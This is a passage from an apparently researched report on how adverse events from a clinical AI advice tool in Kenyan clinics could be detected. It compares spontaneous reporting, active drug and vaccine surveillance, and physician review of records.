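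A ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes high blood sugar ten times as likely, because the table contains only reports, not the number of people who took each medicine. A newspaper story about the drug and diabetes could raise the ratio without any extra cases. Statistical signals are also common. By this standard VigiBase has about 1.2 million of them, or 16% of all its drug-event combinations, and a centre with a handful of staff would have to decide which to investigate.

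Another problem with applying the method to AI Consult is choosing what to compare it with. Reports about medicines mostly describe rashes, fevers and headaches, while reports about a tool that comments on diagnoses will mostly describe wrong or late diagnoses. Compared with medicines, any such tool would have a very high ratio for missed pneumonia, however good it was.

Penda would do better to compare reports on one version of AI Consult with reports on the others. If missed pneumonia made up 40% of the reports on the version in use in March and 10% of those on earlier versions, Penda would have good reason to check what had changed. But this requires a reasonable number of reports, each with the version number.

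### How many reports to expect

Clinicians and patients might report few of the harms. If an AI tool contributed to serious harm in 1 of every 1,000 consultations, and somebody reported 5% of those harms, a clinic network with 36,670 AI-supported consultations would have about 37 serious harms and receive about two reports. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured either for AI Consult.

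The tool would then seriously harm about 37 patients, and the regulator would expect 36,670 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 1.8 reports. If the reports arrive independently, the regulator has a 16% chance of receiving none and a 4% chance of receiving at least the five that Panajotovikj and Mestres require. The network would need 100,000 consultations for the expected number of reports to reach five. Other assumptions give very different numbers.

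| Assumed rate of serious harm | Reports expected if people report 1% | 5% | 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.7 | 18 | 73 |

Only a high rate of harm or an unusually good reporting rate would produce enough reports to analyse. A regulator that receives two reports knows that there may be a problem, but it cannot tell how large the problem is without knowing the reporting rate. Two reports might come from 10 harmed patients if people report 20% of cases, or from 200 if they report 1%.

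The 5% is probably too high for false reassurance, since the hospital doctor in Nairobi doesn't know that a tool was involved. Spontaneous reporting works better for harm that is obvious and unusual, such as a prescription for the wrong drug because the model misread an abbreviation. One well-documented report like that could be enough for Penda to fix the fault.

### What American regulators see

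Even a richer regulator with legal powers does not learn much more from reports. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days, or within 5 if they need to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. Clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

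In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) could study 823 of the about 950 devices with AI that the FDA had authorised at the time, and found 943 reports on them in MAUDE from 2010 to 2023. Laboratory machines that identify microbes and apps that measure blood sugar accounted for 594 of these reports. (Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most reported product types make up 82%.) This concentration may be a poor guide to safety, because the products' manufacturers may be more conscientious about reporting.

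The reports lacked basic information. None gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, but the text of both indicated that the device was not responsible. In another case, a heart scan analysis gave a false negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The manufacturer traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

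Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found few reports. They searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE, the American database of adverse event reports, and found only 52. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, and 22 of those 43 had neither an American report nor a European safety notice. Those problems were presumably found in some other way, such as the company's own testing. Ren and colleagues matched devices by name and may have missed a few, but that is unlikely to explain why half the recalled devices had no report or notice.

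The largest count comes from a Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), which found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Many of these products are machines in which AI does one small part of the work, so a report may concern a cable or a battery. Of 266 earlier reports on devices with machine learning, 16% described actual harm, according to a summary in Sebin and Karaman Sebin's *From model failure to system harm* (2026).

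One product in the Reuters investigation shows how hard such figures are to interpret. The TruDi system helps surgeons see where their instruments are during sinus operations. It was the subject of eight reports in about three years on the market without AI, and at least 100 after the manufacturer added AI in 2021. Some of the later reports described strokes and a punctured skull. Two patients are suing. The company that now owns the system says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. The AI may have caused the rise, but surgeons may also have used the system far more often, and MAUDE does not record how many operations took place.

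Some failures would never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors ignore because they find it useless. The doctors are unlikely to call this a malfunction, so the manufacturer has nothing to pass on. Babic and colleagues also describe a tool that gives every patient an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30% of them have. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because a patient without the disease might have been among the 20% expected not to have it. The fault appears only when somebody compares many predictions with what happened to the patients.

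The American regulator got these results with thousands of reports to search and, until recently, about 40 scientists in its main unit for assessing AI. Reuters reports that about 15 of them left in early 2025. Kenya's Board can't expect to do better by copying the American system on a smaller budget.

### India's scheme for devices

India has had a reporting scheme specifically for devices, the Materiovigilance Programme of India, since 2015. The Indian Pharmacopoeia Commission coordinates it, and monitoring centres in hospitals collect reports from staff. Under the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, a licensed manufacturer or importer must inform the regulator of a suspected unexpected serious adverse event within 15 days of learning about it.

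Such a deadline helps prevent a company from withholding bad news, but it has no effect on harm the company never hears about, and a developer will seldom hear what happened to a patient after the consultation. The hospital centres may therefore matter more. *Study of Adverse Events Associated With the Use of Medical Devices* describes a teaching hospital that collected 80 reports in six months, 15 of them about blood pressure monitors. That is a lot compared with the roughly 225 a year from all of Sierra Leone, although the hospital was running a study at the time and the two sets of reports concern different products.

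An Indian-style centre would probably collect fewer reports on decision support than on equipment, because a nurse can check a suspect blood pressure reading with another monitor, but an officer has no similarly easy way to check a green tick.

### What a report form would have to include

Forms designed for drugs and machines have no good place to record most of these problems. The codes that regulators use to name devices do not identify AI, as *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* points out, so researchers have to pick out the relevant reports by hand. The available terms can be inadequate even for ordinary devices. In openFDA, the FDA's public data service, "Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available" appears 13,293 times for June to October 2026, more often than "Computer Software Problem".

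Reports about AI Consult would also need to record the tool's name and version, what it displayed and what the officer did next, but the Ugandan interviews suggest that this shouldn't be done by adding fields to the form. It would be better to have a button in the clinic's electronic record that attaches the note, the version and the advice automatically, so that the officer only has to write a sentence about what went wrong. The health workers in Uganda said they would prefer to report by WhatsApp, partly because it confirms delivery and lets them send photographs. A photograph of the screen would preserve the colour and the advice, though the clinic would have to keep the patient's name out of it.

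The hospital doctor can't name the software, but he can ask the mother which clinic she went to and when. The national form should have a field for the place and date of earlier care. Penda could then look up whether AI Consult was on and what it showed. The field would also be useful for drug errors, so the regulator could add it without waiting for a law on AI.

The form would need categories beyond injury and malfunction, such as a missed or late diagnosis, advice that did not fit the patient, a correct warning that the clinician dismissed, and alerts so frequent that staff stopped reading them. Officers are more likely to tick the last two if their managers cannot use the report against them. An anonymous form would protect them, but investigators could not ask the reporter for missing details. Confidential reporting to someone outside the clinic network may be a reasonable compromise.

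Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also send regulators an update every three months, covering significant changes to the training data or to the conditions in which people use the tool, and checks on whether similar patients get similar results. An officer at the bedside can't observe any of this. The proposal depends on the regulator having staff to read the updates and the developer knowing where its model is in use.

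The mother could report too, but only if she knew there was something to report. For very little money, the clinic could add a line to the prescription saying that software had reviewed the consultation, with a number to call if the child got worse. She would not have to decide whether the software was at fault, and the clinic might first learn of the pneumonia from her call.

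## What does active drug-safety surveillance find that reports miss?

Even with a phone number on the prescription, the clinic would learn about the child's pneumonia only if the mother called. In active surveillance, staff decide in advance which patients or facilities to monitor and record what happens to every patient, whether or not anyone suspects the product. Because they know how many people they are monitoring, they can turn a count of events into a rate.

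Drug-safety programmes use three main methods. In cohort event monitoring, researchers enrol patients as they start a treatment and record all their health problems for months or years, including problems that nobody would blame on the treatment. In targeted reporting, staff check a group they already look after, such as people on HIV drugs, for only a short list of reactions. A sentinel site is a hospital or clinic that thoroughly records certain conditions in every patient, usually with better tests than nearby facilities have.

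| Method | Who is counted | What staff record | Source of the denominator | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohort event monitoring | Patients enrolled as they start the product, ideally with a comparison group | All health events | Number enrolled and time each person is followed | Home visits or calls |
| Targeted reporting | Patients already attending certain clinics | A short list of reactions | The clinic's treatment register | Time of busy staff |
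| Sentinel sites | Everyone born, treated or admitted at chosen facilities | Chosen conditions, carefully diagnosed | Births or admissions there, or the population served | Training, tests and data staff |

These are hard to price. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* (Schellenberg, Hamel and colleagues, 2026) reports that sentinel hospitals and the recording of deaths in villages took "substantial, dedicated human and financial resources over multiple years", but gives no sum. The cohort study of the same vaccine planned ten home visits per child over about four years for some 45,000 children, which could mean 450,000 visits.

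### Dolutegravir in Botswana

Botswana was already monitoring births when it introduced the HIV drug dolutegravir. In 2014 researchers began the Tsepamo study, which recorded births at eight hospitals. *Neural Tube Defects and Antiretroviral Treatment Regimens in Botswana* (Zash and colleagues, 2019) says the study was designed to examine efavirenz, an older HIV drug. In 2016 the country began recommending dolutegravir for all adults, including pregnant women, according to *Risk of Neural Tube Defects Slightly Higher*. Researchers could then compare babies exposed to dolutegravir with those exposed to older drugs.

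In Botswana's Tsepamo Study, midwives examined every baby, live or stillborn, and described any visible abnormality. If the mother agreed, research assistants photographed major abnormalities, and a specialist in birth defects judged the photographs without knowing which drugs the mother had taken. By 2022 the study covered about 70% of all births in the country (Zash, Holmes and colleagues, 2022, *Update on neural tube defects with antiretroviral exposure in the Tsepamo Study*).

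Neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain or spine, arise in roughly the first four weeks of pregnancy, so the drug that matters is the one a woman was taking when she conceived. In May 2018, during a review of data for new WHO guidelines, the researchers found four such defects among 426 babies exposed to dolutegravir from conception (0.94%). For comparison, AETC, an American training programme for HIV clinicians, reports 3 in 5,787 (0.05%) with efavirenz and 14 in 11,300 (0.12%) with all regimens that did not contain dolutegravir.

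If dolutegravir were no riskier than the other regimens, 426 births would produce half a case on average, and chance would produce four or more about once in 500 times. That is a strong signal, but it rests on four babies, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.94% runs from about 0.4% to 2.4%. The researchers had not planned the analysis but did it after noticing more defects than expected, according to their letter *Neural Tube Defects with Dolutegravir Treatment from the Time of Conception* (2018). This makes their estimate more likely than usual to be too high.

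Spontaneous reports would probably not have revealed the pattern. The eight hospitals had recorded 86 neural tube defects in 88,755 births, according to HCPLive's *neural tube defects in newborns lead to new questions*, so a midwife who saw one had no particular reason to blame a drug. An international registry of pregnancies in women taking HIV drugs could not settle the question either. *Current perspectives on paediatric HIV management* reports that even in 2019 the registry had only 248 births with exposure to dolutegravir around conception, one of them with a defect, and that 7% of its data came from Africa.

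The difference shrank as the researchers in Botswana kept counting. *Dolutegravir in pregnant mice is associated with increased rates of fetal defects* summarizes the later rates given below.

| Year of results | Dolutegravir at conception | Other HIV drugs at conception | Extra defects per 1,000 births |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 0.94% (4 of 426) | 0.12% (14 of 11,300) | 8.2 |
| 2019 | 0.30% (5 of 1,683) | 0.1% | 2.0 |
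| 2020 | 0.19% | 0.11% | 0.8 |

The first figure was probably high largely by chance. Between the first two results, 1,257 more exposed births included one defect, a rate of 0.08%, no higher than with other drugs. The 2019 difference was still barely statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 5.9 extra defects per 1,000). By 2022 Zash, Holmes and colleagues were calling the yearly updates "increasingly reassuring". Studies elsewhere have not found a raised risk, according to *Population-based prevalence of congenital defects in a routine sentinel-site based surveillance system*, a South African paper.

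### What the warning cost

WHO issued a statement within weeks, on 18 May 2018, according to Clayden in *Dolutegravir neural tube defect risk declines but still slightly higher*. It advised women already on dolutegravir not to stop, but said women of childbearing age could take efavirenz instead. aidsmap's *Dolutegravir safety in pregnancy* reports that in July WHO said women could have dolutegravir if they had access to consistent and reliable contraception. European and American regulators also issued warnings. WHO dropped the contraception condition in July 2019, according to *Contraception use and HIV outcomes among women initiating dolutegravir‐containing antiretroviral therapy*, a Kenyan study.

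In the meantime, many women went without dolutegravir, which suppresses HIV more effectively than efavirenz and is less likely to lead to drug resistance. *Community acceptability of dolutegravir-based HIV treatment in women* cites modelling in which wider use of dolutegravir reduced deaths among women.

The effect on prescribing outlasted the advice in some places. *Implementation and outcomes of dolutegravir-based first-line antiretroviral therapy for people with HIV* covers 45,392 adults who started treatment at 59 South African clinics from December 2019, five months after WHO had reversed its position. Women who were not pregnant were still less likely than men to start on dolutegravir, by 18.4 percentage points. In four countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, women aged 16 to 49 were 25% less likely than men of the same age to start on it before and during the warning, and 3%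 less likely afterwards, according to *Persistent sex disparities in access to dolutegravir‐based antiretroviral therapy*. That study combines the periods before and during the warning, so the warning may not explain the whole gap. Both sets of figures measure who got the drug, not how many women became ill or died because they did not get it.

The first warning is hard to fault, because eight extra severe malformations per 1,000 births would have been a serious harm and another drug was available. The contraception condition is more debatable, because it made a woman's HIV treatment depend on whether she could get contraception. The advice could be corrected in a little over a year only because midwives in Botswana kept examining babies.

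### The malaria vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi

The main trial of the malaria vaccine RTS,S found three possible safety signals, so researchers knew what to look for. Among children who got their first dose at 5 to 17 months, those given the vaccine had more meningitis and more cerebral malaria (malaria with coma) than the control group. Girls given the vaccine also died more often than girls in the control group, but there was no such increase among boys. None of these events clustered soon after vaccination, and all three signals may have been due to chance.

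WHO recommended a large pilot of the vaccine before wider use. Health ministries in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi divided the pilot regions into 158 areas. Half, chosen by lot, would introduce the vaccine in 2019, and the rest would wait. Researchers improved testing at 18 sentinel hospitals, and village reporters recorded children's deaths throughout the pilot regions. The manufacturer, GSK, ran a cohort study in separate places. The countries also ran their ordinary reporting systems, with extra training and money.

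*Safety of RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Haine, Oneko and colleagues, 2025) covers a cohort of 44,912 children, half of them from areas without the vaccine. Fieldworkers visited about a week after each of the first three doses, then six weeks and six months after the third. They recorded symptoms, temperature, medicines and any visit to a clinic or hospital. They visited unvaccinated children at the same ages, so that staff had an equal chance of noticing illness in both groups.

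The table compares the trial figures with the results from the pilot areas after two years. The trial figures come from *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children*, and the pilot results come from *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024). A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Signal | Main trial: two vaccine groups v control | Pilot areas: ratio (95% confidence interval) | Cohort: vaccinated v unvaccinated |
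| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meningitis | 11 and 10 cases v 1 | 0.63 (0.22 to 1.79) | 1 confirmed case v 1 |
| Cerebral malaria | 19 and 24 cases v 10 | 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74) | 3 cases v 2 |
| Deaths in girls | 2.4% v 1.3% | 1.03 (0.88 to 1.21), effect in girls relative to boys | 80 deaths v 88 |

The results from the pilot areas were incompatible with the trial's signals for meningitis and girls' deaths. The findings on cerebral malaria were less certain, partly because hospitals had difficulty excluding other causes of coma. The cohort could add little because only five cases occurred among its 45,000 closely followed children during the relevant period. WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021. *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* (Joi, 2026) reports that the final evaluation, after almost four years, found that the vaccine had reduced child deaths by 13%.

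### Getting a comparison without a perfect denominator

Nobody knew exactly how many children each sentinel hospital served, or how many deaths the village reporters missed. Asante and colleagues got around this with a ratio of ratios. In the areas with the vaccine, 2,386 children of eligible age died from causes other than injury, along with 4,419 children who were too old or too young for it. In the comparison areas the numbers were 2,362 and 4,031. The calculation is:

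(2,386 ÷ 4,419) ÷ (2,362 ÷ 4,031) = 0.540 ÷ 0.586 = 0.92

In the raw counts, slightly more eligible children died where the vaccine was in use. But deaths among other children were also higher there, perhaps because of poorer health or more complete reporting. After adjustment for this difference, deaths among eligible children were lower in the vaccine areas. Asante and colleagues calculated the adjusted ratio for each country and combined the results to get 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.02).

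The choice of comparison group could reverse a result. Over 12 months, vaccinated children in the cohort went to hospital with "other" adverse events 14% less often than unvaccinated children in areas still waiting for the vaccine. Compared with children seen at the same sites before the vaccine arrived, vaccinated children went 18% more often. Both differences were too large to put down to chance. Haine and colleagues suggest that publicity and training had made parents and staff quicker to seek or recommend hospital care. The comparison over the same period is more believable because a nationwide change, such as the pandemic, would affect both groups.

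### Routine reports beside active follow-up

From 2019 to 2023, regulators in the three countries received 4,244 reports of adverse events after RTS,S vaccination, according to *Safety monitoring of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine* (Ashie, Mandale and colleagues, 2026). The cohort study supplied 2,865 of them and the sentinel hospitals 1,156. The routine systems supplied 223, or 5%, although they covered a far larger population and the three countries gave 6.6 million doses. Only 18 of those 223 reports concerned serious events.

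The cohort study recorded hospital admissions for any reason, so its larger number of reports does not mean the vaccine caused more harm. But the routine systems clearly missed most serious illness. Schellenberg and colleagues explain that these systems were also unsuitable for comparing areas with and without the vaccine. A clinician in an area with the vaccine might report meningitis in a seven-month-old as a possible reaction, but nobody would report the same case in an area without it, because there would be no recent injection to blame. The vaccine could therefore look dangerous when it was safe. Conversely, a doctor who sees meningitis many months after a dose is unlikely to suspect the vaccine.

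Ghana's experience shows how a targeted search can fail. Staff were supposed to go through hospital records every week for 11 conditions, such as severe allergic reactions and liver failure, but Ghana documented only 16 cases during the whole pilot. Staff had to fit the search around their other duties, and they found the case definitions hard to apply. Some districts without the vaccine thought they were exempt, which ruined the comparison with districts that had it. Reminders hardly helped, but Ashie and colleagues think that at least two people per region dedicated to the search might have helped.

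Finding events was also easier than assessing them. National committees judged the cause of 549 of the 2,149 serious events (26%): 85% in Ghana, 20% in Malawi and 8% in Kenya. They attributed 30 to the vaccine itself. Kenya's committee needed a county team to investigate each case first, and Malawi's stopped working for a long time because it lacked money and expertise. Ashie and colleagues report that the vaccine caused none of the deaths, but Kenya had 374 reported deaths and its committee assessed only 116 serious events. The comparison of death rates between areas is much better evidence that the vaccine was safe.

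Some of the remedies were inexpensive. Ghana got more and better reports after it trained staff in local facilities instead of relying on managers to pass the training down. It also let people send forms by email or WhatsApp, because paper forms had to pass through several levels of administration. Regulators from all three countries attended the meetings of the pilot's independent safety board, where they saw data from every source. There they learned that neighbouring regulators were getting reports from researchers that they had not asked for in their own countries. Investigating serious cases still depended heavily on WHO funding.

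### What outlasted a capacity project

SPaRCS was a project to strengthen drug safety and the oversight of clinical trials in Namibia, Eswatini, Zimbabwe and South Africa. The European and Developing Countries Clinical Trials Partnership funded it for three and a half years from April 2020, and it offers some evidence of what remains when outside money stops. Viljoen, Khoza and colleagues, who ran the project, found at the start that all four countries had working drug-safety centres and some active surveillance, but did very little signal detection (*Strengthening pharmacovigilance and regulatory capacity in Southern Africa (SPaRCS)*, 2026).

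The project held workshops and exchange visits and produced a half-day course that teaches community health workers to recognise and report drug reactions. Trainers tried the course on 50 workers in South Africa, Namibia and Eswatini. The participants knew more afterwards, but Viljoen and colleagues give no figures on whether they reported more. Namibia's safety centre renewed its commitment to quarterly bulletins, and reports there rose steadily, but the paper doesn't include figures for the rise.

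The SPaRCS training manual is still free to download, and the contacts between the countries led to a regional Centre of Excellence for Pharmacovigilance, which opened at the University of the Western Cape at the end of 2024, about a year after the project finished. But SPaRCS did not set up a cohort or a sentinel site, either of which would have needed wages every month. The relationships were also fragile, since the main partners in Namibia and Eswatini both resigned during the project and the others had to replace them.

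### What carries over to clinical AI

A defined cohort is easier to assemble for software than for a vaccine. Fieldworkers had to find the 45,000 children and ask their parents for consent, whereas AI Consult processes every note and could log each consultation with the time and version. Penda would have its denominator with almost no extra work, but it would still have to find out what happened to the patients. As in Botswana, the counting should begin before a new tool or version is introduced and continue after an alarm, because a first estimate may be badly wrong.

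AI monitoring can also borrow the comparison group from drug-safety surveillance, and this may be the most valuable thing to copy. A ministry that introduces a tool in stages could draw lots to decide which clinics get it first, then compare clinics with and without the tool over the same months. A comparison with the previous year would be much weaker, because new software usually arrives with training and attention. Staff might then refer more children to hospital, and the tool would seem to make patients sicker. Even with a comparison group, clinical officers who move between clinics complicate the results because they take what they learned from the tool with them.

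A few sentinel hospitals could find some of the harm that clinics never see. Staff at two or three hospitals near Penda's clinics could ask the parents of every child admitted with pneumonia where the child had been seen in the previous week. Penda could then look up whether the tool was on, so hospital staff would not need to know anything about AI. Analysts could also use the ratio of ratios, with admissions that the tool can hardly influence, such as burns and fractures, to adjust for the unknown number of families each hospital serves. This approach would miss children who went elsewhere or died at home.

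Drug surveillance also relies on the product staying the same, which software may not do. The Tsepamo researchers could add up births over several years because dolutegravir did not change. If AI Consult changes every few months, adding up a year of consultations could hide one dangerous version among several safe ones, and analysing each version separately would leave small groups with very few events.

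A mother in Nairobi also has no record comparable to the vaccination cards that documented almost every dose in the malaria cohort. A specialist can recognise a neural tube defect in a photograph without knowing the mother's treatment, but for a missed pneumonia, somebody has to judge whether the child already had it at the clinic and whether the officer should have noticed.

Finally, active surveillance needs a funder. GSK financed the vaccine cohort, and all three regulators had made their approval conditional on safety monitoring. Kenya's new guideline would require developers to monitor real-world performance, but a clinic network that builds a tool on another company's model could hardly afford hundreds of thousands of home visits.

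## What does expert review of patient records find?

A cheaper way to look for harm, even where nobody suspects it, is to pay physicians to read records that the clinics already have. If the software has stored the officer's original note, its own advice and the officer's final note, a reviewer can judge whether the advice was dangerous and whether the officer followed it.

The most detailed review of AI Consult's advice is the safety review by Agweyu and colleagues, which covers July to September 2024. Officers asked the tool for advice in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. They could choose among four kinds of feedback. The review covers only the longest, which gave several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests and treatment. Most officers preferred something shorter. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found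 that the long version made up 15% of uses between February and October 2024, compared with 61% for a one-paragraph summary. Some officers kept the long version for complex cases, so the reviewed visits may have been more complex than average.

### Thirty reviewers and 1,469 records

The researchers drew 1,500 visits at random, in proportion to the patients' age groups. Penda advertised for reviewers on social media, received 162 applications and hired 30 doctors who were registered and practising in Kenya. After a half-day workshop, the doctors scored 30 practice records from the sample, for which four of the study's authors, two of them from Penda, had already agreed on the right answers. All 30 doctors met the passing standard, which let them differ from those answers on up to half of the questions, but never by more than one step on the scale.

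Excluding the practice records and one routine follow-up visit left 1,469 records. One doctor read each record, and a second doctor independently read a random tenth of them.

The reviewers first judged the notes that officers had written before they asked AI Consult for advice. They had safety concerns about 547 notes (37%), most often because of an inappropriate medicine (272) or because the officer had not considered a serious possible diagnosis (230). In 137 cases (9% of all records), they thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. AI Consult's advice therefore has to be compared with care that was often risky without it.

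### What was wrong with the advice

The reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8%, 95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.3). They considered 37 of these major and 78 minor. The problems included 54 inappropriate medicines and 37 omissions of a serious diagnosis, and were similar to those in the officers' own notes.

The reviewers also found invented or inaccurate content in 50 records (3.4%). The model read "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although somewhat lower readings are expected in Nairobi, which lies at about 1,800 metres. The second mistake is more dangerous than the first, which is so odd that most officers would notice it. The oxygen warning looks like ordinary caution, and an officer who believed it might send a healthy patient to hospital.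 In 20 of the 50 cases, the reviewers did not explain the mistake clearly enough for anybody to classify it.

Officers had noticed similar faults. Obong'o and colleagues spoke to 42 members of Penda's staff, 26 of them clinical officers. Four people said the tool misidentified medicines, and one said it mistook Zefcolin, a local cough syrup, for an antibiotic. Others said it suggested medicines that are not available in Kenya and tests that the clinics seldom do, and that its advice on dehydration and diabetes differed from national protocols.

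But the officers rarely recorded such complaints in the software. They rated 31% of the tool's responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs up. Reviewers found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the records they examined, which is hard to reconcile with those ratings even if the long responses were worse than the rest. A clinic network that relied on thumbs-down ratings to detect problems would miss most of them.

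Penda's own early audit was just as reassuring. Its quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 with enough documentation to analyse, according to Korom and colleagues. If the true rate had been 7.8%, an audit of that size would find no unsafe advice only about once in 3,000 times, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The audit team probably defined harm more strictly. At the 2.5% rate of major concerns, a clean result would occur about 8% of the time, which is unremarkable.

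### Correct guidelines, wrong advice

Reviewers judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses at least mostly followed local guidelines. Only 14 did not, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses did. A response can mostly follow guidelines but include one bad suggestion, or leave out a diagnosis that the guidelines would cover only once someone had thought of it. Automatic checks against guidelines would be cheap, but they could easily miss most of the advice that worried the physicians.

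In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) evaluated AIFYA, a tablet application for newborn care in Bungoma, a rural county in western Kenya. AIFYA links every recommendation to a page of the national protocols. Two newborn specialists assessed its advice in 118 scenarios, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated 88 recommendations correct, 18 partially correct and 12 incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines. Five citations were wrong, so at least seven of the 12 incorrect recommendations came with a correct citation. A busy nurse might well take that citation as proof that the advice was right.

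In 40 scenarios with difficult doses or fluids, four recommendations were incorrect. Most of the discrepancies involved weight adjustments for extremely premature babies, for whom the margin for error is very small. Kuria and colleagues used these findings to improve the dose calculations.

The researchers picked the scenarios to cover particular conditions and levels of difficulty, so the 12 incorrect recommendations do not mean that 10% of AIFYA's advice is unsafe in routine use. They also did not examine what clinicians did with the advice or what happened to the babies. It would be fairly easy to find out what clinicians did, since they have to accept, change or reject every recommendation and the software logs their choice.

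### Did officers prefer the bad advice?

In the AI Consult safety review, Agweyu and colleagues report that harmful advice ended up in the final notes 58% of the time, while officers acted on beneficial advice only 22% of the time. They conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance. If so, having a clinician make the final decision would be worse than having no safeguard.

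But the two percentages measure different things. Officers appeared to adopt 67 of the 115 harmful responses (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly. The 22% appears to be the 118 notes, out of 547 that had a safety concern from the start, in which the officer's changes removed the risk (67 notes) or only reduced it (51).

| | Harmful advice | Helpful advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as uptake | The harmful advice appears in the final note | The officer changes the note and reduces a risk |
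| Result | 67 of 115 (58%) | 118 of 547 (22%) |
| If the officer changes nothing | Can still count as uptake | Cannot count as uptake |

Officers acted on the tool's helpful guidance in 118 of the 480 visits where it could have changed a risky plan, or 25%. In the other 362, they carried on with the risky plan. Using these 480 visits as the denominator is better, but it makes little difference to the result.

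The last row of the table matters more. Suppose an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic and AI Consult approves it. The reviewer marks the advice as harmful, finds the antibiotic in the final note and records that the officer took up harmful advice, although the officer changed nothing in response to it. This seems to have been common, because when the researchers rechecked the cases marked as major, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already chosen.

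Officers made no changes prompted by the tool in 62% of all visits. If all 115 harmful responses had only endorsed a mistake already in the note, and officers had left 62% of those notes unchanged, about 72 would have counted as uptake. The actual number was 67, or 58%, so officers' tendency to leave notes unchanged could produce a similar figure by itself. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in at least one case the officer followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

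*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) counts only advice to change a care plan. Health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, wrote a plan for each patient, read comments from a large language model and revised the plan. A physician then saw the same patient and made a separate plan. For each patient, the model suggested on average 1.98 changes that would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's and 1.32 that would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second.

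The health workers in Kano were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad, but they did not prefer the bad ones. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard for judging the suggestions, and another language model sorted them into good and bad. The health workers also knew that nobody would be treated according to their plans, which may have made them less careful. Still, the Kano test is fairer than the comparison of 58% with 22%, and it suggests that Penda's officers were mostly reluctant to change what they had written. Such reluctance is also a problem, because officers passed over helpful guidance in 362 visits, more than five times the 67 in which harmful advice reached the final note.

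### Officers with and without the tool

The safety review has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients would have received better care without AI Consult. Korom and colleagues compared officers with and without the later, automatic version. From January to April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software recorded its responses but did not display them ("shadow mode"). The study covers nearly 40,000 visits.

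A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. In the main part of the study, after officers had a month to get used to the tool, those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) than those who didn't. Diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and about 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and about 57% without it.

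These error rates are very high. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, says the improvement may be exaggerated because the starting point was high and diagnostic errors were measured in an unusual way. The definition of an error was broad. A physician could mark down a diagnosis because the officer had not listed anaemia as a second problem, or a treatment plan because it did not mention advice to the patient.

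Broad definitions could favour AI Consult, because the tool encourages officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors in history-taking fell by 32%, more than any other kind, and they are the easiest to correct by writing down something the officer already knew. Some of the improvement is therefore probably better documentation. But the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines, which is harder to explain this way, and officers with the tool spent about three minutes longer on each visit.

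OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and chose the physicians on the panel. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random allocation and blinded ratings make such a comparison hard to bias, but both organisations had an interest in how broadly to define an error and which results to emphasise. An independent group should repeat the ratings.

The ratings also give some idea of how much a green tick is worth. When the tool's last response on the diagnosis was green, the physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, compared with 46.2% when it was red. For treatment the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. The colours are informative, but an officer who takes green to mean that the treatment is right will often be wrong, at least by the panel's standard. (These figures include shadow-mode visits, in which the officer saw no colour.)

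### Twelve safety reports

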